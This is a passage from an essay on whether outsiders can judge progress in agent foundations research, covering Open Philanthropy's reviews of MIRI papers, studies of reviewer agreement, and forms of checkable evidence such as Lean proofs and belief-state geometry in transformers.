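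As an experiment, this had obvious gaps. The reviewers weren't given another research group's papers to judge on the same form, so we can't compare their verdicts with how harsh they usually are. They also knew whose papers they were reading. One professor had already looked at two or three other MIRI papers, "not very carefully", and had reacted to them in much the same way. The sample is also small, and only part of it is public. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers, none on *Optimal Predictors* or logical induction.

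### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Both kinds of reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was the main exception, and *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews.

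Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI (2016) still announced the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to reward MIRI for drawing attention to the alignment problem early and for the time its staff had spent on the review, so the amount is a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of the papers.

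After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy wrote that all the reviewed work together was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called this comparison "bemusingly unfair". He said he would be ecstatic if a bright mathematics PhD student at Oxford, told to work on AI safety and then left alone, produced something like MIRI's output. He also found the point about supervision a little confused, because it is much easier to make quick progress filling in the details of an established field than laying the foundations of a new one. He suspected that the reviewers had mostly judged how impressive the theorems were, while he cared more about whether MIRI was building a useful theory.

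Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, replied in the comments that he cared a lot about theory-building too. He quoted external reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems they were meant to address. Cotton-Barratt conceded the point and admitted that he hadn't looked into the matter carefully enough. He attributed the remaining disagreement to how each side treated work whose value MIRI couldn't explain clearly. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that the work might not have much value.

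The comparison is hard to use as evidence. Open Philanthropy didn't say what sort of student it had in mind, and the advisers had no actual student's work to compare with MIRI's. The comparison also covered only five results, which MIRI had picked partly to represent its newer staff.

### What Soares predicted

Beckstead suggested the grades "good", "meh" and "bad". The table compares Soares's forecasts with the reviews Open Philanthropy published. "Quality" is the external reviewers' overall opinion, and the advisers answered the other two questions.

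| Paper | Question | Good / meh / bad | What the reviews said |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | Quality | 10% / 65% / 25% | An "important milestone", and exceptionally well written |
| HOL | Progress on the agenda | 50% / 25% / 25% | One adviser: "a meaningful step forward". The other: it advances a natural approach |
| HOL | Help with AI risk | 15% / 30% / 55% | One adviser: "fairly typical". The other: less promising than usual |
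| *Inductive Coherence* | Quality | 20% / 60% / 20% | One reviewer: not particularly interesting. The other: "not extremely impressed" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Progress on the agenda | 45% / 40% / 15% | Does little about the risk of faulty reasoning |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Help with AI risk | 20% / 35% / 45% | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |
| Online learning | Quality | 8% / 57% / 35% | One reviewer: gaps in the proofs. The other: adds "very little" |
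| Online learning | Progress on the agenda | A little lower than for *Inductive Coherence* | Hardly addresses the obstacle |
| Online learning | Help with AI risk | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |
| *Optimal Predictors* | Quality | 25% / 35% / 40% | Not published |

The reviewers didn't use Beckstead's grades, so readers have to infer them, and some reviews could be read as either "meh" or "bad". But only the external review of the HOL paper is clearly "good" on quality. If the external reviewers judged independently, Soares's numbers imply about a 51% chance of at least one "good" among the five published. So he had a fair idea of how often academics would like MIRI's work, but didn't foresee which paper they would like.

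His best prediction was about the online-learning paper. He expected reviewers to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and they did. The paper is about a forecaster that hears predictions from a set of "experts" and has to learn which to trust, even though it learns some outcomes only after very long delays. One reviewer asked why MIRI hadn't simply used the standard method, which gives each expert a weight and shrinks it as the expert makes mistakes.

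Soares answered that the standard method fails and that the paper included an example designed to show it. Suppose the outcomes come in runs, each many times longer than all the earlier ones together. A single fair coin toss decides whether a run is all 1s or all 0s, and the forecaster sees none of the run until it ends. The best forecast is then always 50%. But after a long run of 1s, the expert who always predicts 1 has the best record, so the standard method confidently predicts more 1s and is wrong half the time. If Soares was right, the reviewer had missed something in the paper. An outsider can check the example with pencil and paper, so this isn't a case of something only insiders can see.

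Soares also predicted that most reviewers would find *Inductive Coherence* well written and correct but wouldn't see what it was for. One professor said almost exactly that. The prediction is less impressive than it looks, because he based it on reviews MIRI had already received from an AI conference.

He was most clearly wrong about the HOL paper. He expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The reviewer understood both the theorem and the way around it. The paper builds a tower of systems like the one in MIRI's work on self-trust. A taller tower lets a program approve more successive versions of itself, but it needs a stronger assumption about infinite sets, which the reviewer paraphrased as "hey, there are some pretty big sets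 out there!" The reviewer also noted that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that the authors didn't seem to have built the part that would check such a program's proofs.

So MIRI's director underestimated how well a suitable outsider would understand one of its papers. This evidence comes from only one reviewer and one paper, and Open Philanthropy had found it particularly difficult to recruit anyone with the right background. But if outsiders couldn't follow the work, one would expect the director to have overestimated the reviewer's understanding.

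### Whether the results were correct and hard to get

Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone said the online-learning result was wrong. The first external reviewer found several problems in the proofs and said that the "validity of the results cannot be established", but did not say the result was wrong.

One problem was in a part of the argument that, roughly, treats the difference between two experts' records like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The reviewer worried that the length of the game depended on outcomes that hadn't happened yet, and that the definitions gave the gambler a hint about that length. If so, the game might not be fair, and the rest of the proof wouldn't follow. The second reviewer also complained of "hand-waving".

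Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor wrote a note confirming that the quantities in question depended only on earlier observations, and MIRI added the clarification to the paper. The reviewer had suspected from the start that the proof could be fixed, and nobody showed that the theorem was false. But the authors had left out steps that a careful reader needed, and an outsider pointed this out, so outsiders did better than insiders at checking correctness here.

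The reviewers were also good at judging how hard the proof was. One thought an expert could reproduce the online-learning results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up properly. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main ones "in a day or two". MIRI's own proof had taken less than a week. Soares called the second review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it, though it was the harsher of the two about the paper's importance. For the HOL paper, the reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year.

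But the form had reviewers estimate how long comparable progress would take someone already "working on these questions", which left out the step Soares cared about most, thinking of the question. His complaint that the reviewers had judged the easy part is fair, though the form is more to blame than they are. The HOL reviewer volunteered that planning the project took "nontrivial conceptual leaps" and was the less predictable part of the work, so an outsider who knew the area could evidently notice this kind of difficulty.

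### Whether they advanced MIRI's agenda

The advisers had the harder job because they had to judge progress toward a goal whose importance most of them doubted. Soares expected them to feel unsure why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty, and they did. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the paper. The one who reviewed the online-learning paper didn't know exactly what obstacle MIRI had in mind and offered several guesses.

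Even so, the first of these advisers came close to identifying what MIRI found interesting. The adviser didn't expect the paper to help much, but added that it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had two notions of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile them. That conflict led to logical induction. The adviser had learned of the conflict from a MIRI blog post and could imagine becoming more excited if it worked out, but was "still not super optimistic".

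MIRI already had logical induction by the time Soares made his forecasts, and it was on Beckstead's list as a "secret result" for Christiano and Dewey only. MIRI's researchers, who thought the conflict was important, knew that it had led to a result. The adviser, who had doubts, may not have known. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that MIRI's researchers had better research taste, because a fair test would have asked both sides a year earlier.

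Some of the disagreement was about standards. One professor pointed out that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes double-exponential time, and thought this clearly mattered for a theory of reasoning with limited resources. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, the algorithm needs about four billion steps when n is 5, and more steps than there are atoms in the visible universe when n is 10. Soares agreed about the mathematics but compared the algorithm with the ideal theories MIRI had started from, which no computer could run at all. To him, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress.

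The same professor also asked why these were the right properties for a reasoner to have. Logical induction addresses that question better, but not the complaint about speed.

Open Philanthropy noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood the alignment problem more deeply, which would suggest that insiders are better able to recognize progress. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may have been more sympathetic to begin with. Four advisers are too few to separate the two explanations.

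### The dispute over which papers to review

Lewis was surprised that MIRI had submitted papers it considered technically unimpressive. People already worried about the quality of MIRI's research because it had published so little. Lewis would have sent whatever looked best by academic standards.

Soares had sent a different list, of the results he considered MIRI's most important. He counted the conflict between *Inductive Coherence* and the online-learning paper as a single result, and thought neither paper was very interesting alone. Open Philanthropy had the two papers reviewed separately. Soares had also offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other by updating on evidence must start by assigning some probability to what their opponents will really do, which is hard to arrange when the opponents are reasoning about them in the same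 way. Soares gave this paper at least a 40% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, his highest estimate for any paper, but it didn't meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria.

He added that there had been few papers to choose from, since MIRI had released only ten directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. If he had been trying to impress academics, he would have picked the grain of truth paper and Critch's work on cooperation between programs.

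The two organizations had also misunderstood each other about what the reviews would mean. When Soares said the papers were unlikely to be praised, Open Philanthropy thought he meant that the external reviews would be weak evidence but that its advisers' reviews would still count. He meant that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, and that the advisers would need to talk to MIRI to see why the papers mattered. MIRI was therefore surprised by how heavily the decision relied on the advisers' reviews, and Open Philanthropy was surprised by MIRI's reaction. The misunderstanding is plausible given the published emails, because Beckstead had asked which outcomes he should treat as informative and the public part of Soares's reply is almost entirely forecasts.

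For these reasons, the review is a poor measure of MIRI's best work. They don't excuse the forecasts that turned out wrong, though, because Soares knew which papers the reviewers would get.

### What the advisers and Dewey misunderstood

Dewey's write-up partway through the process showed that he had come away with different ideas from the ones Soares thought he had explained. That write-up isn't public, but the published reviews contain similar misunderstandings, so outsiders can see roughly how large they were.

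One adviser wrote that MIRI expected robust reasoning to be "meaningfully analogous" to logical reasoning, so that whatever blocks proofs would also block practical AI systems. Soares said this wasn't quite the idea, because the systems he had in mind needn't resemble theorem provers any more than people do. He said MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for writing down claims like "this program outputs 7", and would happily switch to a better one.

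Another adviser guessed that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because an advanced AI might rewrite itself to fit some ideal theory of reasoning, so people should understand that theory first. Soares found this fairly plausible but said it wasn't one of his main concerns. He thought of the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Given a function that returns how good the universe will be if an AI takes a particular next action, the AI needs to find an action that makes the result large, although it can't work out the result for every action. He found it worrying that nobody knew how to do this correctly even in principle.

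But the same review also said that methods with a sound theory behind them are probably safer, which Soares said was close to his main reason. The advisers moderately misunderstood why MIRI chose its problems, but they described quite well what the papers proved.

Cotton-Barratt had a similar experience over a longer period. MIRI's researchers repeatedly failed to explain something to him and then succeeded more than a year later. For example, he had thought decision theory was pretty irrelevant to AI safety, and he came to see how it could matter. He took this as good evidence that the researchers sometimes have correct intuitions before they can express them. But he also thought natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain, so each failure made him a little less confident that MIRI was right. Both inferences seem reasonable. His experience fits the weak claim well, because he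 eventually understood without becoming an agent foundations researcher.

Dewey's write-up was also an easy and effective way to test whether Soares was making himself understood. The other advisers had spoken with MIRI far less about its reasons, and nobody seems to have tested their understanding in a similar way before they met to reach a verdict.

### Whether they would help make AI safe

Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisers that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. One adviser on the HOL paper expected future systems to use logic when it was handy rather than reason mainly by proving theorems, and concluded that "we probably don't live in a world" where the paper's problem arises. The other was also skeptical but thought there was room for legitimate disagreement, and rated it about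 as promising as other safety research.

The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* preferred research like Double Q-learning because it identifies a flaw in a real system and corrects it, while *Inductive Coherence* only guarantees what a reasoner will do eventually. Q-learning, a common way to train a program by reward, estimates the value of each possible action and assumes that the program will take the one with the highest estimate. The estimates contain errors, and the highest is often high because of an error, so the program overestimates the value of its actions. Double Q-learning reduces this problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to value it.

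Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but thought the machine learning community would do the work without MIRI. He also agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He disagreed with the advisers about how dangerous that would be and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

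Soares and the advisers had made much the same prediction about how AI systems would reason, so deep learning's dominance since 2016 doesn't settle the argument in the advisers' favor. It is evidence against the hope that theorists could steer AI toward a more principled design, since they haven't. But it doesn't show whether people can safely align deep learning systems without the theory, which was the more important disagreement. Reviews of individual papers, including those from 2016, couldn't have settled that question.

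### The 2017 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it would probably need a stronger case for MIRI's research, or some other new achievement, to keep renewing its support two years later. It changed its mind sooner, and in October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, with Beckstead again as investigator (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had rejected the year before. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called the grant by far the largest contribution it had received.

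Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, it had made more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Second, it had received a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated them highly. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

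Open Philanthropy and its advisers were still skeptical of the research on balance. But Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It said that one such review wouldn't normally earn a laboratory a grant of this size, and that MIRI's record and unusual perspective had also counted.

An outstanding researcher outside MIRI had recognized something valuable in agent foundations, which shouldn't happen if the strong claim were true. Soares had also said in 2016 that MIRI could raise Open Philanthropy's opinion of its work, which he expected to happen through better communication. The opinion did rise, but the new review doesn't show that better communication was the reason. A different person was reviewing a different paper, and logical induction is a much more substantial result than the two that preceded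 it. Sending the new paper to the professors who had disliked those two would have been a useful comparison, but if Open Philanthropy did so, it hasn't published their answers.

It is also unclear how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. Suppose a strong researcher has a 5% chance of being very enthusiastic about theoretical work of no real value. If ten such researchers read it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be very enthusiastic. A single glowing review is therefore much stronger evidence if only one person was asked than if many were.

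Outsiders also cannot read the reviewer's reasoning. Early in 2018, a philosopher of science asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated the grant. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* reports that Open Philanthropy said its assessment rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, but that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The same piece argues that a panel of experts should have judged the work, not one anonymous person. The secrecy is a loss because readers must take the most important favorable opinion of logical induction on trust, whereas they can read the complaints about *Inductive Coherence* and decide whether they are fair.

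The new grant also settled Lewis's bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher who had long written about AI risk. Each had put up $1,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be more favorable. Lewis conceded and acknowledged that MIRI was doing better than he had thought, and Shulman gave the $1,000 to MIRI. But they had bet on a funder's opinion, which had changed largely because of one person's review.

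## Whether insiders agree on what counts as progress

The anonymous reviewer who admired logical induction may have seen something others missed, or may just have had unusual taste. One way to find out would be to ask several people with similar knowledge separately and see whether they agree. Likewise, if years of work on agent foundations let people perceive real progress, two insiders who judge the same results independently should tend to agree on which ones are progress.

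They wouldn't have to agree all the time. Suppose someone shows two insiders a series of pairs of results and asks each of them which result in the pair was the bigger advance. If each insider is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two insiders who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the pairs. If each were right 60% of the time, they would agree on only 52%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. So insiders could have fairly good judgment and still disagree often.

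The formula doesn't hold if insiders' mistakes aren't independent. If every insider had learned from the same mentor to prefer results about self-reference, their agreement would add no evidence, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru. Agreement therefore supports the claim that insiders see something real only if there is more of it than chance, shared training or shared loyalty would produce. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If insiders who judged separately agreed no more than chance, it would be hard to believe that they were all clearly seeing the same thing.

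### What a clean test would look like

An organizer could collect results from the field, remove the names, and ask insiders to judge which result in each pair is more progress before they discuss them with anyone. Thirty pairs would be a reasonable start. Two people choosing at random would agree on 20 or more pairs only about 5% of the time. But two insiders who were each right 80% of the time would agree on that many only about two times in three, so the organizer would want more pairs or more insiders.

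To rule out shared training, the organizer could recruit people who came to the subject by different routes and give some skilled logicians the same material and the same number of hours. The organizer could also mix in decoys, which are results written in the field's style that someone has already shown to be dead ends. Insiders who rated these as highly as the rest would be responding to the style. Removing the names would reduce the effect of loyalty, but in a field this small most insiders would recognize any published result, so the organizer would have to use unpublished notes or students' work.

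No well-known study has tested whether insiders agree on what counts as progress in agent foundations. In the 2016 review, two advisers assessed most of the papers, but they knew who had written them, and none of the advisers worked in the field at the time.

In that review, Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's four advisers. This could be due to deeper understanding, sympathy left over from his work with MIRI, or chance. If optimism had nothing to do with experience, the most experienced of the four would still be the most optimistic one time in four.

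Experience has also made people less favorable toward the work. Christiano moved away from MIRI's approach, and by 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that it would succeed in time. This makes it hard to argue that people see more promise in the work the longer they spend on it.

### Wentworth and Garrabrant on MIRI's record

Two insiders compared their judgments in public in 2021, after Wentworth published a research plan that began with resolving the basic confusions about agency. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. MIRI had spent years on what looked like the same problem without solving it, but Wentworth didn't think this was strong evidence that the problem was hard. He thought MIRI had mostly not been aiming directly at a general theory of agency, and he had found the subject tractable when he aimed at it himself.

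Garrabrant, then at MIRI, disagreed. He divided MIRI's research into three periods, beginning in 2001, 2014 and 2017, and said that almost everyone involved had changed from one period to the next. He still thought that all three groups, and Wentworth too, were pursuing roughly the same thing. He attributed this to agency being a natural subject that different people converge on, rather than an idea that each group passed to the next.

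This is the argument from agreement, made by an insider. It has some force because the people changed, and a new group could easily have taken a different direction. But the groups were far from independent. Each worked at an organization that already had a view of which problems mattered. By Garrabrant's account, one of his best-known works, *Embedded Agency*, grew out of that view. To write this overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of its world, he started from MIRI's existing research and tried to explain what would make someone interested in it. Wentworth's agreement is stronger evidence because he came from outside MIRI, but he knew *Embedded Agency* too, and Garrabrant believed Wentworth considered his own agenda especially close to it.

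Wentworth then went through MIRI's work piece by piece. He called all of it great and much of it brilliant, but he didn't think most of it belonged to a general theory of agency. He saw the research on agents that act on proofs, and the paper on the grain of truth problem, as useful examples from which someone might later work out the theory. Logical induction did seem to him part of the theory, because its criterion, though not its algorithm, should apply even to a bacterium. But he expected it to reveal little about a bacterium that older theorems hadn't, and thought it mattered mainly for reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself. He thought *Embedded Agency* came closest to the general theory, though the theory wasn't quite its focus.

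Garrabrant and Wentworth traced much of their disagreement to reflection, which Garrabrant considered more central to agency than Wentworth did. Wentworth expected reflection to become far easier to understand once people understood simpler things, such as how an agent can make a map of the world that leaves out most of the detail and still reason well with it. He thought researchers could understand the agency of a bacterium without fully understanding that of a human, but not the other way round.

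Another participant asked Wentworth whether he would see progress if someone instantly solved every problem MIRI had worked on. He said he would expect a lot of general theory to come with the solutions. But if someone solved the self-trust problem without making progress on more basic questions, he would be very suspicious and expect the solution to fail in practice. Self-trust was one of MIRI's main problems, so he might have doubted a theorem that MIRI's researchers would once have celebrated.

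Garrabrant eventually proposed that Wentworth count MIRI's lack of progress at least as heavily as if MIRI had worked on exactly Wentworth's problem for half as long. He estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, or 40 years of one person's work, which would count as at least 20 years on Wentworth's problem. He didn't think this was a large reason for pessimism. Wentworth largely agreed, and each endorsed the other's research.

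Their agreement is weak evidence that either was right, because they were friendly, had read each other's work, and were replying to each other in public. Their disagreement is more informative, since loyalty should have made it smaller. They agreed that the work was good and roughly on what to do next, but they disagreed about how far MIRI's results had advanced a theory of agency, which is the question on which insiders are supposed to have the greatest advantage over outsiders.

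Garrabrant suggested that such differences can arise without anyone being mistaken, because people have different research skills. He said that models based on proofs might have been the most fruitful for Benya Fallenstein, but not for him or Wentworth. Choosing problems that suit one's skills is sensible, but it means that an insider's sense that a problem is promising partly reflects what that insider is good at. A funder who relies on that sense may learn more about the researcher than about the problem.

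Insiders also disagree about more basic questions. Yudkowsky thinks most alignment researchers can't recognize progress, and in 2025 commenters on Altair's essay did not agree even on what kind of subject agent foundations is.

### How often experts agree in machine learning

It would be unfair to expect more agreement in agent foundations than in fields where people can run experiments. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured agreement among its reviewers in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. In 2021 they didn't tell the committees about the experiment.

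Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported that the 2021 committees made different decisions about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35%, because both would have rejected most papers. The real committees therefore disagreed only about a third less often than random committees would have. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

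The 2014 committees did about as well, disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers when random choice would have given about 62. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) recalled in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that this surprised some researchers, although guesses made before the experiment had been roughly right.

The committees were much worse at agreeing on the very best work. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special attention at the conference and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choice would have put about one paper on both. Insiders in agent foundations claim to recognize rare, deep ideas, which is closer to choosing papers for special attention than to weeding out poor ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the organizers also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

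Unanimity within a committee wasn't a reliable sign either. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. MIRI's researchers have been a group about the size of one committee, so an outsider who hears that they all consider a problem deep should wonder whether a second group with the same training would have agreed.

The organizers also asked authors to rank their own submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time, even though nobody is more of an insider to a paper than the people who wrote it. If each co-author's errors were independent, agreement on two thirds of the comparisons would mean that each was right about 79% of the time, so co-authors could disagree this often and still have real knowledge of which paper is better.

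### Agreement among AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides data from AI safety itself. It tested whether AI models could predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer, which first required measuring how often the researchers agreed with one another.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part in the study, recruited through the MATS research fellowship and the Constellation research center. All ten did empirical work, and the proposals were for empirical projects, so the study did not test how well anyone judges theory. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that an AI system's overseers haven't designed tests for. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, then split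 into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

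Baig and colleagues built their final test from these confident judgments. They kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Often no researcher from the other discussion group had scored both proposals, so to estimate human accuracy they randomly drew one of that group's scores for each proposal and checked which was higher. Ignoring ties, the result matched the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate was 83%.

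The NeurIPS committees also agreed 77% of the time in 2021, but chance agreement was higher there, so the same rate reflects less agreement beyond chance. The last column of this table gives the judges' agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance.

| Judgments | Agreement | Expected by chance | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 74% | 62.5% | 31% |
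| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 77% | 65% | about 35% |
| Co-authors ranking joint papers | about 67% | 50% | about 33% |
| *TASTE*, before discussion | 53% | 50% | 6% |
| *TASTE*, confident and after discussion | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| *TASTE*, final 92 pairs | 77% | 50% | 54% |

The last row overstates how often the researchers generally agreed, since it covers only cases in which one of them was confident and saw a large difference. The 53% is a fairer measure of how often they agreed about an ordinary proposal, though they had little time to think. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

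Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to see why people disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Agent foundations researchers would probably find disagreements about facts harder to resolve, because they rarely have an experiment that could settle one.

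The effect of confidence is somewhat encouraging for insiders. If people can tell when their own judgment is reliable, it makes sense to ask agent foundations researchers separately which few results they are surest about, then compare their lists. Disagreement about ordinary papers would then matter less. The evidence for this effect is thin, however, because the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

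### What the models' scores add

The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues point out that the others included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Language models trained on a vast amount of researchers' writing still can't predict what ten researchers will like. This is only limited evidence that research taste can't be put into words, because some of the failure has another explanation. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, but did badly when they answered the same one. It seems to have favored whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the judges were instructed not to focus on that.

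The comparison with humans was also uneven, because the researchers had talked to each other and the models hadn't. When a commenter raised this, a *TASTE* co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

Predicting what experts prefer is also different from predicting what will work. Baig and colleagues note that other projects have measured research taste by citations or by how experiments turned out. By such measures, experts might agree with one another without being good at recognizing which research will succeed, and a judge who often disagrees with them might be good at it.

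## What evidence of progress could be made public

Even when experts agree on which work is good, outsiders who can't examine the work have to take their word for it. Agent foundations researchers could reduce that dependence by publishing evidence that outsiders can check, of which there are at least six kinds. No single kind is enough to answer all four questions about a result: whether it is correct, whether it was hard to get, whether it advances the agenda, and whether it helps make AI safe.

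### Proofs

A proof can convince readers who distrust its author, because they can check each step themselves. Proof assistants such as Lean automate this checking. The author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to study only the definitions and the final statement.

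Some of the field's ideas already exist in this form. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains a Lean version of the theory of programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Readers have to trust ten definitions, but the proofs add no unproved assumptions. Outsiders can also see where the established results stop. The outcome is still unknown for some pairs of programs, and all of these cases depend on one open problem: whether a formal system can show, within a fixed budget, that a false sentence has no proof within that budget.

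A related gap appears in a survey by the mathematician Lionel Levine, *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). Critch's result for programs with limited budgets holds only when the budgets are large enough, and Levine asks mathematicians to work out how large. He wants them to first establish a condition that Critch's theorem requires, then use "the repaired cooperation argument". His wording implies that the original argument needed repair, and formal checking is good at exposing such problems.

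A machine-checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* stresses that the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone carelessly defined "cooperates" so that a program that runs forever counts as cooperating, Lean would still accept theorems proved from that definition. Lean also can't check whether a definition fits real agents, which is the main doubt about agent foundations.

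A hard proof used to be reasonable evidence of insight as well, but AI systems have made it weaker evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and noted that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. In some smaller projects, people now do little of the proving. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, while the human author chose the questions, selected results and checked the main definitions.

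This helps Soares's case in one respect, because that paper's human author still found the question, and Soares thought reviewers had overlooked that part of the work. But difficulty, one of the two things outsiders could judge well, is now weaker evidence that anyone understood something new.

Later that month, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, made a similar point about their whole subject. They wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, they said, but AI companies were now producing solutions too fast for anyone to extract the ideas. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026)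 that the value lies in understanding. But he expected the medalists' objections to look less convincing over time, since mathematicians have absorbed long and strange proofs before and can again.

The medalists' view of progress resembles Yudkowsky's "conceptual clarity", but it offers little support for the claim that only insiders can recognize progress. They describe a public process in which mathematicians give talks about a new idea, argue over it and simplify it until, ideally, any graduate student can learn it from a textbook.

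### Predictions about trained networks

Researchers can also use a theory to predict what they will find inside a neural network, and then look. Unlike a proof, this test can show whether an idealized model describes anything real.

A good example concerns what an ideal predictor has to remember. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching partway through a cycle and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and the two are equally likely. Both observers should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but only the first knows that the digit after that will be 0.

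An observer's "belief state" is the set of probabilities they give to each position in the cycle. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of physicists' work on chaotic systems, implies that a network that learns only to predict the next digit still has reason to distinguish "01" from "10", because the difference will affect its later predictions. With three possible positions, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, so the theory also predicts a geometric pattern that researchers can look for.

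In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on a different three-state source. The source's belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They searched the network's 64-dimensional internal activity for a flat slice in which each input landed on the belief state it corresponds to, and found one, with the fractal clearly visible.

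A flexible enough search can find a pattern in almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. They fitted the slice on 20% of the inputs and found the same picture in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually as the network trained.

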